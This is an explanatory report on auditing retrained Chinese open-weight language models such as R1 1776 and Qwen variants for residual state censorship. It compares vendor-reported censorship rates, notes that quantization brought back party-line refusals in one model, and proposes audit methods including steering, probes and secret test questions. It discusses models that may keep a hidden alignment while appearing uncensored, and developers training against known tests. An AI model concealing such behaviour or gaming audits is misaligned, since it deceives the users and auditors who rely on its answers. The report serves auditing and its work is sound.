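Perplexity's *R1 1776* is a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters. The company tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using people and language models to judge how likely it was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Rager and colleagues examined a related 70-billion-parameter model derived from Meta's Llama. They found it robust to censorship, but a quantized copy gave refusals that matched the party's position.

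Quantization saves memory by storing each weight less precisely, which could undo a small correction. For example, if Perplexity's retraining had changed a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to one decimal place would make both values 0.5 and erase the change. Real quantization is more complicated, and this may not be what happened.

This is the best evidence that a cause of censorship can remain in a model whose answers show no censorship. It is weaker support for internal audits, because Rager and colleagues found it with a method that works through text. The finding also may not apply to the full R1 1776. DeepSeek's own Llama-based model produced falsehoods much less often than the original R1, possibly because Llama was uncensored to begin with, so Casademunt and colleagues left it out of their study.

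Other companies report large improvements. The table gives the share of answers that each company's test counted as censored or as repeating the official line.

| Company | Original model | Before | After | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | 86.7% | 3.5% | 113 sensitive questions by Pan and Xu, in Chinese |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 46.6% | 4.0% | 500 of its own |
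| Hirundo | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 89.8% | 2.8% | 500 of its own |
| Nous Research | Qwen3.8-27B | 22% | 0.9% | 803 of its own |

All of these companies tested their own models and measured only the answers. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no independent replication of Interpretic's or Hirundo's results as of 1 November 2026. It also reports that Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published no paper or code. Interpretic warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct, so its 3.5 percent figure is not an error rate.

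Luria writes that Hirundo removed the Communist Party's alignment from its models' weights. The drop in censored answers is consistent with removal, but also with training that only hid the alignment. One comparison in Hirundo's code tests still showed a significant gap after the change.

The two companies that started from Qwen3.8-27B got very different scores for the original model, 86.7 and 22 percent. Interpretic asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Nous Research took its prompts from English-language sources and included broader subjects such as education and the environment. Its propaganda score counts only answers that adopt the Chinese state's account, so a model that refused every question would get zero, the best possible score.

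Nous Research also scores answers for facts, from 0 to 5, to check whether a model is just refusing. The score rose from 2.32 for Qwen to 2.98 for Arete-27B, its modified version of Qwen, so Arete-27B is not just refusing. But Nous Research used another model, Inkling, as a teacher, so Qwen may not have known some of these facts before. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored only 2.58 even though its answers contained almost no propaganda, which shows that a model can miss facts for reasons other than censorship.

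The judge in the Nous Research test didn't know which model had written an answer and had to quote the phrase it considered propaganda. The company published the prompts, the required facts and the judge's instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test. Anyone who does should add questions about Western governments, because Nous Research set out to "reinforce Western values" and its propaganda score covers only the Chinese state's account.

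The Spanish company Multiverse Computing has been less consistent about publishing its tests. *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) came with the code and data for its evaluation, but Multiverse Computing (2026) reports results from an internal benchmark for its later versions of GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6.

An auditor could start by quantizing the modified model, training a copy briefly on unrelated text, and repeating the questions in several languages, since similar stress tests exposed the smaller R1 1776. The auditor could then add the original model's political direction to the modified one in gradually increasing amounts. If a small amount brought back the official line, while the same relative amount had little effect on a model that was never censored, the old mechanism would probably still be there. The auditor should not mark the seller down only because the model still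 represents Tiananmen as a sensitive subject.

### Access, scale and legal power

Outsiders can do none of this when a company withholds the weights, as Alibaba does with Qwen4-Max. API errors can also hinder output tests of closed models. The public project SpeechMap got many errors from the API for the earlier Qwen-Max and interpreted them as an extra layer of censorship. Frank also had to discard several Qwen models he accessed through an API because they returned too many errors.

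Model size is another obstacle. Frank's nine main models have between 3.8 and 9.4 billion parameters, while the largest current models have a trillion or more. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics processor. R1 takes up about 1,340 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000, which would fill 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and processing text requires more memory still. For this reason, Casademunt and colleagues tested only prompting methods on their three largest models.

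Some internal methods have worked on larger models. *Refusal Steering* used a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters, and Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on Kimi K3. Tracing the individual parts of a censorship mechanism may get harder as models grow, since single attention heads mattered less in the larger models Frank compared.

The authorities with the most power over these models have little reason to use it to audit for state-mandated censorship. China's regulator can demand a great deal from Chinese developers, but it wants the models' answers to follow the official line. American purchasing guidance discourages agencies from asking for model weights.

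American companies that build on Chinese models may be easier to reach. According to Luria, House committees are investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and the programming software company Cursor over their use of such models. Cursor built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi, and Airbnb's customer service uses Qwen. A company can let an auditor inspect a model's weights only if it runs downloaded weights on its own machines instead of calling the developer's API.

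Buyers could also require access to a model's internals in their contracts. A vendor unwilling to hand over its weights might agree to run an auditor's probes on its own machines and return the readings. The auditor would then need some assurance that the vendor had tested the same model it sells, which could come from comparing the tested model's answers with those of the model on sale. The auditor would also be wise to keep some questions and probes secret so that developers can't train against them.
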